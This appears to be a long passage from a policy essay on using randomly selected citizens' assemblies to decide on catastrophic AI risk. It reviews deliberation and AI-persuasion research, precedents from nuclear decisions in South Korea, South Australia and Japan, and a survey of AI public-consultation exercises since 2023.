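It is more honest to show the members every witness's estimate, with the reasons for it, than to reduce the range to one number. If five witnesses estimate 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the mean is 5.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.4%. All three are reasonable averages, but the highest is 13 times the lowest. Showing all the estimates has drawbacks too. Some members will pick the number that suits them, and others will conclude that nobody knows anything and side with whichever witness they liked.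 If the assembly insists that the highest credible estimate stay below its risk ceiling, one very alarmed witness could block everything, unless the members first vote on which estimates they find credible.

### Evidence that members can't see

Developers hold much of the best evidence, including how often their models misbehaved in tests and how well their safeguards worked, and they largely decide what to publish. An assembly can't summon them unless a law gives it that power. A developer could send a likeable engineer and a ten-page summary, and the members couldn't tell what the summary left out.

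Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. A convincing demonstration that a model can help someone make a pathogen may also show how to make it, and a hundred assembly members who go home after each weekend session can't reliably keep that secret.

One option is to give security clearance to a few members, perhaps ten drawn by lot. Vetting takes time and may exclude people with debts, criminal records or relatives abroad, so the cleared group would be less representative than the rest. Its members also couldn't explain their conclusions. If they could say only that the evidence had reassured them, the other ninety would hear the conclusion but not the reasons for it. Lafont objects to the same problem when outsiders defer to an assembly.

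An independent evaluator who reports to the assembly is probably a better choice. The assembly should appoint the evaluator itself, because Landemore and Tang objected that the labs engage the evaluators in Amodei's plan. The evaluator could leave dangerous details out of its report but state what it tested, how sure it is of its conclusions, and what the company refused to show it. The members would then be trusting the evaluator instead of the developer. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and their staff may have worked for the developers or hope to. Two evaluators working separately would give the members some check, but would cost twice as much.

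In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate challenges secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. An assembly could have its own advocate to question the developer and the evaluator in private. The advocate would know the members' worries but couldn't discuss with them what the developer had said.

The members could also announce that they will treat missing evidence as a reason for caution. This would encourage disclosure, but it would be unfair to a developer with a sound security reason for withholding evidence. The evaluator should therefore be able to confirm such a reason.

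Finally, the evidence may change before or after the vote. The resolution could list the events that would reconvene the assembly, such as a serious incident or a tenfold change in the evaluator's estimate. Returning members would remember what they had learned, but some would drop out, and lobbyists might know who they are by then. New members would need to take the whole course. Replacing a third of the members each time would be a reasonable compromise. The evaluator should decide whether a listed event has occurred, since a commissioner who liked the first verdict would have a reason to overlook such an event.

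### Whether members learn

Across 100 quantitative studies of democratic innovations from 1980 to 2020, mini-publics changed participants' policy opinions and improved their knowledge and reasoning skills. People who did not take part can learn from mini-publics too, so a good assembly report could help inform the wider public. In survey experiments around 13 mini-publics, with more than 10,000 respondents, most groups of voters gained policy knowledge about equally, with slightly smaller gains among racial and ethnic minorities and some income groups.

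Giving people a booklet isn't enough. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who were given only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 mini-publics and found that reasoning improved significantly where members first took part in group-building activities and then deliberated for a long time. This favours holding an assembly over several weekends rather than one packed weekend.

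America in One Room had a control group of 844 voters, who answered essentially the same questions without the briefing or the discussions. A change seen only among the deliberators is therefore unlikely to come from that week's news. However, people who agree to spend a long weekend in Dallas talking about politics may be easier to persuade than most. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that when both groups were surveyed again about a year later, they differed significantly in how they intended to vote. Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy* adds that the deliberators voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy preferences they had reached in Dallas.

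Marina Lindell notes that people who know less tend to change their opinions more. This is desirable if the briefing is sound, but the same people would be the easiest to mislead with a slanted one.

The evidence on learning is only partly encouraging for AI risk, because knowledge tests ask questions with right answers, such as which law is in force. Assembly members can likewise learn what an AI model did in a test, but there is no established answer to whether a witness who estimates the risk at 20% is a better judge than one who estimates it at 0.1%.

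### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) argues that discussion often makes people more extreme instead of wiser. A group that already leans one way tends to end up further in that direction, an effect known as group polarisation. This is partly because members hear mostly arguments for the side the group already favours. They also become reluctant to mention facts that contradict an emerging consensus. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, he describes a jury deciding how much a company should pay for misconduct that injured a child. Before the jurors talk, the median of their preferred awards is $1 million. If they are already angry with the company, group polarisation would push their joint award above that figure.

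The objection applies directly to votes about risk. In the 1960s psychologists found that groups often chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone, and later work found that groups that started out cautious could become more cautious. Members at one table who lean towards accepting a risk of 1 in 10,000 might therefore accept 1 in 1,000 after discussion, while a more cautious group at the next table might end up accepting no risk at all.

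*The Empty Chair* (2025) recounts a "Deliberation Day" in Colorado at which Sunstein and his colleagues saw like-minded groups polarise. After discussion, liberal participants moved further left on three political issues, and conservatives moved further right. Deliberative polls instead assign people to groups at random, so that most groups contain both sides, and give them balanced briefings and a moderator.

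With these precautions, polarisation mostly disappears. Across 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants, researchers compared small groups' opinions on each issue before and after discussion, which gave 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the middle, and groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of the pairs. Individual participants still changed their minds, moving by about 0.2 on average.

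The same data are somewhat reassuring about domination. Groups moved towards the opinions of their male members in fewer than half of the cases, and the same was true for richer and better-educated members. Opinions within groups became more alike in about 60% of cases, though usually only slightly. However, sex, income and education are imperfect signs of who spoke most, so a confident speaker could still sway a group without showing up in any of these figures.

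America in One Room is a harder test because it took on issues that bitterly divide American voters. On 26 of the 47 proposals, most Republicans and most Democrats started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 over the weekend, and the change was statistically significant on 19. Persuasion claims significant depolarisation on all 26. The numbers may differ because Fishkin and colleagues also count it as depolarisation when both parties end up on the same side, even if they are no closer together. Fishkin invented the method he was testing, but the control group and the size of the changes make the main result hard to dismiss.

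AI risk may be easier in one respect, since opinions about it don't yet follow party lines as closely as opinions on immigration do. But a citizens' assembly is more exposed to group pressure than a deliberative poll, because its members have to agree on a text. Organisers can reduce the pressure by having everyone fill in a confidential questionnaire at the start, midway through and just before the vote. If one table's average ceiling rises a hundredfold in a weekend, the facilitators should find out why and move its members to other tables.

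### AI tools in the assembly

AI could do some of this work. Stanford's online deliberation platform has an automated facilitator that shares out speaking time and detects abusive remarks. It once served 2,069 small groups, which would otherwise have needed more than 500 human moderators working in 19 languages. Automation would save little in a national assembly of 100, which needs about a dozen facilitators, and a good human facilitator also notices when someone has gone quiet because she is upset.

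AI can also summarise what members think. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, the Habermas Machine, which turns a group's opinions into a consensus statement. In a large British study, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But a summary that people like could still hide the views of the thirty members who would refuse any risk. Members can watch and object when human staff group their ideas on a whiteboard, but an AI system's choices are much harder to follow. Members should therefore be able to correct any summary before they vote on it.

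Low and colleagues built a platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent people. The agents' opinions resembled one another more (0.745 on a measure where 1 means identical) than opinions that agents wrote after interviewing their users about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase about technical safety governance. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected the language model's tendencies, so agents like these couldn't consent to a risk on anyone's behalf.

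The riskiest use of a chatbot is as a source of information. It can answer questions when expert witnesses aren't available, but it can make things up, and it can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in 18,978 written conversations. Their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities, and first appeared in June. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI system or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and AI moved people by 4.6 points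 more than that. Even after coaching from the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved people by 4.1 points less than AI did.

The effect extended to donations. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered little, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false. Months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but an assembly's members may vote the next morning, before the effect has faded.

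The participants were paid volunteers in private chats with strangers. Assembly members would have facilitators, witnesses and one another to correct a false claim, and nobody has tested whether AI could out-persuade experts in that setting. Still, the findings suggest some simple precautions. The assembly could limit a chatbot to short, slow answers, have staff check its claims, and leave a week between members' last use of it and the vote. The assembly can't stop members from asking their own chatbots at home, so witnesses should expect to answer arguments from chatbots.

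Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using the changes of opinion in deliberative polls as the standard for whether an AI system's influence is acceptable, because people in those polls change their minds after hearing balanced information and opposing views. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed topics covering 65 policy proposals with one of six AI models, which had no instructions to persuade. Opinions on these proposals tended to shift in the same direction as they had in four earlier deliberative polls, one of which was about chatbots. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

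In the deliberative polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it did not change significantly after the AI conversations. This difference matters for an assembly because talking to a chatbot may give people similar information, but it doesn't make them face someone who disagrees. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to match the standard, and admit that AI may reach the same result in a different way. Extinction was not among the topics, so these results don't show that a chatbot is safe to consult about it.

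Another problem for an assembly on AI risk is that the most capable models come from companies whose releases it may be judging. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Using models from several developers might not help much, since Hewitt and colleagues found that all six models they tested had very similar effects on people's opinions. Developers may also share an interest in a lenient ceiling on risk.

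Even announcing the use of AI could bias the panel. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as fact-checking and summarising, and randomly varied whether a person or AI would do them. People were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and expected the deliberation to be worse. The effect was stronger among people who thought AI was dangerous. If the invitation letter mentions an AI facilitator, the people most likely to refuse the risk may throw it away. For this subject, human facilitators and witnesses are worth the extra money, and AI is best kept to translation and transcripts that staff can check.

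### What legislators know

Legislators have much better tools for finding things out, and the supervisor has none of them. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath. Members of Congress can see classified information without the usual security clearance, which removes much of the difficulty over secret evidence. They also have professional staff, and a member who has sat on a committee for ten years can often tell when a witness is avoiding a question.

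Legislators aren't free to act on what they learn. Fishkin and colleagues describe how party whips press representatives who stray from the party line, while activists threaten to run someone against them in the next primary. A representative who finds a witness convincing may still vote the other way. Companies can also lobby representatives for years. An assembly that meets for four weekends, with two six-hour days each, gives its members 48 hours on AI risk, and few legislators outside the relevant committee could spend that long on it.

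A legislative committee could summon documents and executives on an assembly's behalf, and let the assembly's members attend the hearings and ask their own questions. Citizens and politicians have worked together in this way before. In a German field experiment, 435 randomly selected constituents took part in assemblies with their members of the Bundestag, the national parliament. Afterward they had more trust in politics, and more confidence that they could influence it, than 2,748 others from the same districts, according to *The Impact of Citizens’ Assemblies on Democratic Resilience*. In an assembly on AI risk, the legislators should probably leave after the hearings, because they are used to speaking in public and most of the assembly's members are not.

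## Earlier cases in which citizens were asked to accept a hazardous technology

No government seems to have asked a random sample of its citizens to accept a chance of human extinction. The nearest precedents concern nuclear power. Between 2012 and 2017 the governments of Japan, South Australia and South Korea each asked a few hundred citizens to judge a nuclear proposal. The South Korean participants voted to finish two reactors, and the South Australian participants refused to take other countries' nuclear waste. Support for giving up nuclear power grew among the Japanese participants, but their government later returned to nuclear power.

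### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near the south-eastern city of Ulsan. The project was nearly 30% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Moon halted the work for three months and commissioned a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction or abandon it. He promised to follow the result "no matter what" (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Participants also answered a separate question on whether the country should reduce, maintain or expand its use of nuclear power. *Why deliberative polling?*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, argued for consulting citizens because the choice raised questions of value, which technical experts would otherwise settle by their own values.

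According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, the organisers surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. That is about 30%, a much larger share than usually answers an assembly's invitation letter, though these people had already agreed to answer a survey. The organisers then drew 500 members, balancing them by sex, age and whether they supported the reactors, opposed them or were undecided. Most citizens' assemblies don't balance their members by attitude. All but 29 of the 500 stayed until the final vote.

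Members had 33 days to prepare. They received a 70-page book in which each side had written its own chapter, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. A panel of nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. After 11 video lectures, the members met for three days in October. In each of four sessions, they heard from both sides and talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and then each group asked each side one question. Many complained that an hour was too short, especially since they spent much of it agreeing on their questions.

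*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 members were undecided before the three days of deliberation and about 13 afterwards. In the final count, 59.5% favoured resuming construction and 40.5% favoured abandoning it. The gap was about 90 people, so the members who began undecided could have tipped the result either way. Support for the reactors grew in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

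On the wider question, 53.2% wanted less nuclear power, 35.5% the same amount and 9.7% more. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) concludes that most members wanted both to finish the reactors and to scale back nuclear power. But the two totals are consistent with as few as 13% of members holding both views. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, plausibly suggests that those who held both cared most about safety and wanted less nuclear power, but thought the country couldn't switch to renewable energy immediately.

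Moon accepted the verdict within two days. He thanked the committee that ran the poll for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people", according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. He kept his policy of a gradual nuclear phase-out, and many anti-nuclear groups said they would respect the result. Since 2018 a group of ordinary citizens has observed the construction and proposed improvements, as Kim Yong-woo reports in Asia Economy.

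Construction resumed, as the members had recommended. The phase-out, which they had also backed, lasted only until the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned it after his election in 2022. In January 2026 the energy ministry was preparing to decide on two more large reactors, this time after analysing opinion surveys, according to Asia Economy. Any members who voted to finish Shin-Kori 5 and 6 on the understanding that they would be among the last reactors did not get that outcome.

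The people living near the plant had the most to fear but no special say in the poll. Almost 4 million people live within 30 kilometres of it, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima, and The Diplomat criticises the poll for giving too little consideration to local residents. They make up about 8% of the national population, so a proportional sample would give them roughly 37 of the 471 votes. A year before the poll, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake had struck less than 50 kilometres from the site. Some nearby residents joined Greenpeace in a lawsuit to cancel the construction permit, and evidently did not think the poll's participants had consented for them. They finally lost in the Supreme Court in 2021, as Baek recounts in *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval*.

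### Foreign nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016 an official inquiry recommended that South Australia set up a business storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. Premier Jay Weatherill's government first convened a jury of 50 citizens to choose the issues everyone should discuss. It then sent staff to 120 places around the state. A second jury, of more than 300 citizens, had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste.

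Over six days the South Australian jurors heard dozens of witnesses and considered the results of the statewide consultation. They were not a random sample of the state, because only people who opted in could serve, as *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, from the industry-owned World Nuclear News, complains. The same complaint applies to nearly every citizens' assembly, including the Korean poll that the industry welcomed, though the Korean organisers could correct for volunteers' attitudes to the reactors.

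About two thirds of the jurors opposed storing the waste "under any circumstances", according to The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017). It is hard to say how many had changed their minds. Weatherill cited a survey of 4,000 people in which 43% supported pursuing the plan and 37% opposed it. The Ecologist's *How the South Australians who dumped a nuclear dump*, an account by opponents of the plan, cites the government's consultation of more than 6,000 people, in which 53% were against and 31% were for. Even if 53% of the population were opposed, a jury of this size would be very unlikely to have two thirds opposed by chance, so either the six days increased opposition or opponents were more willing to serve.

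Weatherill told the state parliament that the jurors' central theme was trust (Parliament of South Australia, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, 2016). They distrusted the inquiry's findings and the economic modelling behind the plan, and they doubted that the government could build and run the facility. Better safety engineering would not have resolved their doubts about the government, since a well-designed facility can still have an incompetent operator.

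Aboriginal witnesses also moved the jury. Some came from lands such as Maralinga, where Britain tested nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. They asked the jurors to help them protect their land. Weatherill said that many had expected the majority to override them and were pleasantly surprised when non-Aboriginal jurors helped. He added in Parliament of South Australia's *House of Assembly* (2016) that Aboriginal communities did not all agree, and that one representative was willing to discuss the plan if it brought real benefits.

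After the verdict, Weatherill shelved any change in the law but did not drop the plan, arguing that only a referendum could show broad public support. Even if voters approved it, the Aboriginal community at the chosen site could veto it. But the opposition party had withdrawn its support in the week after the jury reported, and other parties said they would block a referendum. In June 2017 Weatherill declared the plan dead. He told Richardson (2017), in *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*, that he did not regret staking it on a jury. The jury weakened the plan, but it is hard to know whether he would have dropped it if the opposition had kept supporting it.

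### Japan after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, a close circle of officials and companies dominated Japanese energy policy and allowed only token public participation, according to *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*. In August 2012 the government held a deliberative poll on three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20% to 25%. The share in 2010 was 26% (The Japan Times, *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll*, 2012).

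About 285 randomly selected people attended Japan's two-day deliberative poll on energy choices. They spent a total of six hours discussing the options in groups of about 15 and questioning experts, according to Eco-Business' *Deliberative opinion poll conducted on future energy choices*. The Korean participants had much more preparation. *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) finds that Japan's participants were also far less representative of the population than Korea's. Japan did not involve the interested parties, and its government was much less committed to the result.

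The organisers polled members twice before the discussions and once afterwards. Support for zero nuclear power rose from 32.6% to 41.1% and then to 46.7%, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. More than half of the rise came before the discussions, perhaps because members had been reading about the subject. Zero was the most popular option but fell short of a majority. *Energy Solutions* puts support for the option with the most nuclear power at 13% in all three polls, although Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options* reports that it fell.

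Most members judged the options by safety. *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations* reports that only 16% chose a stable energy supply as the main criterion, 2% chose cost and 1% chose preventing global warming. Members also found no authority they could rely on, even among nuclear specialists, according to *Nuclear energy policy and national deliberative poll*. Someone who trusts nobody's estimate of a danger can still sensibly choose to avoid it, as long as avoiding it doesn't create a worse one.

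In September 2012 the government announced a strategy to end nuclear power in the 2030s. Business groups and towns with nuclear plants objected, and the cabinet agreed only to take the strategy into account. In December the governing party lost an election to the Liberal Democrats under Shinzo Abe. They called nuclear power an important source of electricity in their 2014 energy plan. In 2015 they set a target for nuclear power to supply 20% to 22% of electricity in 2030, which falls within the option that 13% of the members had chosen. In 2025 the government dropped its aim of reducing reliance on nuclear power as far as possible.

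The poll had a direct effect on national energy policy, as PA Times says, but only for a few months. Local opposition had a longer effect because Japanese power companies customarily seek the agreement of the host town and prefecture before restarting a reactor. That opposition, stricter safety rules and court cases kept many reactors idle for years after the national government wanted them restarted.

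### Danish consensus conferences and a jury on genome editing

Denmark used small panels of citizens to judge technologies while researchers were still developing them. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The panel of about 15 lay people opposed the genetic engineering of animals, and parliament excluded such work from a national biotechnology research programme.

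The members of a 1989 conference on food irradiation, which kills germs in food, saw little need for the process and were willing to permit it only for dried spices. Parliament took much the same position. The members had considered the benefit of each use separately, and accepted a process they otherwise disliked where there seemed to be a good reason for it. An assembly on AI could similarly permit a model for drug research in a closed laboratory and refuse its general release.

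These panels were small and made up of volunteers, so they were not a statistically representative sample of Danish opinion. They had influence mainly because members of parliament knew the Board and often followed its conferences, so their influence depended on politicians' goodwill. Parliament ended the Board's public funding in 2011, and the Board became an independent foundation.

The organisers of a 2022 British citizens' jury on genome editing chose 21 people with personal experience of inherited conditions. They met for four days near Cambridge to discuss whether the government should ever consider allowing doctors to edit the genes of human embryos to prevent serious genetic diseases. British law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A clear majority thought the government should consider changing the law, on conditions that included strict regulation, a limit to serious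 diseases and fair access for people who couldn't pay.

The jury asked the government to consider permitting embryo editing, which is weaker than granting permission, and the government had neither commissioned the jury nor promised to act. The members knew better than a random sample of the public what living with a genetic disease involves. But they also had an unusually strong interest in a cure, and editing an embryo would affect descendants who could not take part. An assembly on AI made up of patients waiting for new medicines would have the same firsthand knowledge of disease, and would probably accept more risk than the public. Their testimony would be valuable to a randomly selected assembly, but they shouldn't replace it.

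### What separated acceptance from refusal

The three nuclear proposals differed in too many ways for any single factor to explain the verdicts. Japan's poll, for example, took place only 17 months after Fukushima, and South Korea's took place six years after. The proposals also differed in what the members would have lost by refusing, which is easy to overlook.

| Case | What refusing meant | What the government promised | Verdict |
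|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017 | Writing off 1.6 trillion won of work | To obey | 59.5% for finishing the reactors |
| South Australia, 2016 | Forgoing income that jurors doubted would come | To take advice | About two thirds against the waste store |
| Japan, 2012 | Doing without reactors that were nearly all idle already | To take the result into account | 46.7% for zero, the most popular option |

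Trust in the operator matches the verdicts less closely than the South Australian jury suggests. Korea's nuclear industry had covered up a power failure at the neighbouring Kori plant and falsified safety documents for reactor parts, and The Diplomat describes growing public distrust of nuclear experts. A majority still voted to finish the reactors. Stronger safety was the additional measure members chose most often, at 33.1%. People may accept a hazard from an operator they don't fully trust if refusing looks expensive, and ask for closer supervision instead. An AI developer that has already trained a costly model could benefit from the same reasoning.

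Moon stopped construction before the poll, and critics said that the halt pressured members to vote against the reactors. Without it, though, the operator could have kept spending, and every week of work would have made abandoning the project look more wasteful. The three-month halt cost about 100 billion won, according to Jung, or about 6% of what the operator had already spent. A developer that halted an AI training run for a comparable period might lose its lead over its rivals. Asking citizens before the run begins would avoid most of that loss.

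The form of the question may also have mattered. Korean members could picture two specific reactors, each with a known design and location. South Australian jurors had to imagine circumstances in which they would accept an undesigned facility run by a government they distrusted. Unsurprisingly, most found none. A yes-or-no question isn't necessarily fairer, because although members don't have to write conditions, someone else then decides which conditions apply if they say yes.

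A government's promise to follow the members' decision comes too late to explain why people came to trust or distrust a technology, but it may affect how members vote. Members have a reason to consider the drawbacks of their decision if they expect the government to carry it out. If they expect to be ignored, they can use their vote to protest. None of the three cases tests this directly. The promise had a clearer effect after the vote. Moon reversed his own campaign pledge because he had promised to follow the result, while Japan's government had left itself free to do almost anything with the result.

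The most troubling difference between the cases is how much the participants heard from the people most exposed to the hazard. South Australia's jurors heard from communities that nuclear testing had already harmed and rejected the proposal, while Korea's members heard little from residents near the plant and accepted it. A government that wanted approval could cynically conclude that it should exclude the people most exposed.

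However, local people don't always refuse. In 2020 a South Korean committee asked 145 residents of Gyeongju whether the nearby Wolseong nuclear plant should build more storage for spent fuel. Asia Economy's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown* (2020) reports that support rose from 58.6% at the first meeting to 81.4% three weeks later, and was at least 65% even among those living within five kilometres. The plant would otherwise have had to shut down, so refusing would again have had serious consequences. Asia Economy's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that opponents called the process invalid because it excluded the citizens of neighbouring Ulsan. The choice of which areas counted as affected had settled much of the question before the residents were asked.

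### How far the nuclear comparison goes

An accident at Shin-Kori could be terrible, but people outside the affected area could help. The Fukushima accident forced about 160,000 people from their homes, and the rest of Japan could house them, pay compensation and investigate what went wrong. A government can also close other reactors after an accident at one. None of this would be possible after human extinction, and it might not be possible after a lasting loss of control over AI.

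Engineers can also estimate the chance of a reactor accident far better than anyone can estimate the risk from a frontier AI model. International guidance sets a target for new reactors of no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of severe core damage per year. Two reactors that exactly met this target for 60 years would have about a 0.12% chance of such an accident. Engineers can partly check these estimates against experience. The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five of them. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor each year, worse than the target of 1 in 10,000 for older reactors. Estimates of reactor risk can therefore be too low, but people can discover this and improve the designs.

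The Korean vote therefore doesn't establish the highest risk from AI that citizens would accept. The 0.12% figure is close to the invented model's 0.2% chance of extinction, but it refers to damage to a reactor core, which would usually kill few people or none because the containment building is there to hold in the radiation. The organisers also asked members about a construction project, not whether they would accept a probability, and members weighed the project against electricity supply, jobs and the money already spent.

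Most Korean members would share in the nuclear reactors' electricity while living far from the danger, which is a good reason to doubt whether they could accept it for Ulsan. Members of an assembly on AI would all face the risk they were voting on, so they would be less tempted to impose it on someone else. But Weatherill could offer a veto to the community that would live beside the nuclear waste because only one site was involved. An AI catastrophe could reach everyone, so the same offer would bring back the paralysis of needing everyone's consent.

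Refusing a dangerous AI model also protects a country less than refusing nuclear waste does. South Australia could keep foreign waste out by not accepting it, but a country that refuses an AI model may still be harmed if another country permits it. Like the French and Irish assemblies, an assembly on AI could recommend laws only for its own country. Its members would need to know whether their refusal would prevent the risk, delay it, or only move the developer elsewhere.

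Some lessons from the nuclear cases apply more strongly to AI. The South Australian jurors did not have to calculate the risk of a leak to decide that they distrusted the people making the case for the project. Assembly members can check even less about AI, so the record of the developer and its inspectors would be some of the best evidence available to them. Members can judge whether the company has reported its own accidents promptly, and whether it has kept earlier promises when they became expensive, without settling how likely extinction is.

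The Korean practice of asking about both the project and the general policy is also worth copying. Isozaki notes that some Japanese newspapers reported the vote to finish the reactors as a public rejection of Moon's phase-out. Members' answers to the policy question showed that it wasn't. An AI developer whose model won approval could likewise mistake that for support for more powerful models, or deliberately present it that way. The ballot should have separate questions on whether members accept this model and whether they want more powerful ones. If members accept the model only on condition that development slows afterwards, they should write that condition into the permission, because the Korean members got the reactors they approved but not the lasting reduction in nuclear power they wanted.

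## Deliberative exercises on AI since 2023

Nobody seems to have held a ballot like that on AI yet. But since 2023, companies, universities and governments have asked several thousand people for their considered views on AI, mostly about how chatbots should behave and what governments should regulate.

| Exercise | Date | Commissioner | People | Lottery? | Question | What happened to the result | Catastrophic risk? |
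|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution | 2023 | Anthropic | About 1,000 | No | What principles should a chatbot follow? | Anthropic trained a test model on it and later gave Claude one of the principles | No |
| Recursive Public | 2023 | OpenAI, through a grant | 1,067 | No | What are the priorities for governing AI? | Advice to OpenAI | Only if participants raised it |
| Community Forum on chatbots | October 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | 1,545 | No | How should chatbots treat users? | Advice to Meta | No |
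| People's Panel on AI | November 2023 | Connected by Data, a British campaign group | 11 | Yes | What should governments and companies do about AI? | Public recommendations | Not as a separate question |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February to April 2024 | Belgian government | 60 | Yes | What part should AI play in the EU? | Advice to the government | Not as a separate question |
| Alignment assembly | March 2024 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | About 450 | Yes | What should Taiwan do about false information and AI scams? | A law on fraud followed in July | No |
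| Community Forum on AI agents | October 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | About 900 | Unclear | How should AI agents treat users? | Advice to Meta | No |
| Poll on Colorado's AI law | October 2025 | Stanford | 254 | Unclear | How should the law regulate decision-making algorithms? | Colorado replaced the law in 2026 | No |
| Swiss citizens' assembly | November 2025 | EPFL | 40 | Yes | What should Switzerland do about AI? | 20 published proposals | Only in a survey beforehand |
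| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | 503 | Unclear | How should companies develop AI agents? | Advice to the companies | No |
| Engaged California | From May 2026 | State of California | Open to all | No | What should the state do about AI and jobs? | State departments must use it where practicable | No |
| European Citizens' Panel | Ended November 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | Yes | How can the EU strengthen democratic life? | 23 recommendations to the Commission | Not as a separate question |

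None of these organisers seems to have asked members to accept a stated amount of catastrophic risk, such as a 1 in a million chance per year. No mini-public seems to have addressed loss of control or superintelligence either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, held a Pro-Human Assembly in 2026, but it is unclear whether it chose participants by lottery. If it didn't, the assembly's views would be those of people who already cared about the subject.

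### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta's forum of October 2023, the largest exercise in the table, was a deliberative poll that Meta ran with the Behavioural Insights Team and Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its survey panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to the forum and put another 1,502 in a control group, which only answered the questionnaires. According to Chang, Ciesla and colleagues' *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 controls answered both questionnaires.

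Drawing the controls from people who had also volunteered was a good idea, because volunteers for a weekend about AI differ from everyone else. But about 74% of the controls stayed to the end, compared with only 39% of the people invited to deliberate. Those who gave up their weekend may have been keener on AI than those who only had to fill in a second questionnaire, which would make the two groups less alike at the end than at the start.

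Participants discussed 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should identify themselves as bots, whether they should use emotional cues, and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Even 12 hours would have allowed only about 19 minutes per proposal. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against.

The questionnaires also asked about AI in general.

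| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants in all four countries thought better of AI after the forum, although they had also learned about its faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. The share who thought that chatbots would stop students from thinking critically fell in every country, by 7.1 points in Brazil but only 0.7 in the United States. Familiarity may explain part of the change, since about one in ten participants tried a chatbot for the first time between the two questionnaires.

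If an AI company concluded that deliberation makes the public friendlier to its products, that conclusion would be a poor guide to a vote on catastrophic risk. Someone who learns that a chatbot can give biased answers may accept that risk because she can check the answers or stop using the chatbot. Neither step would protect her from a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen.

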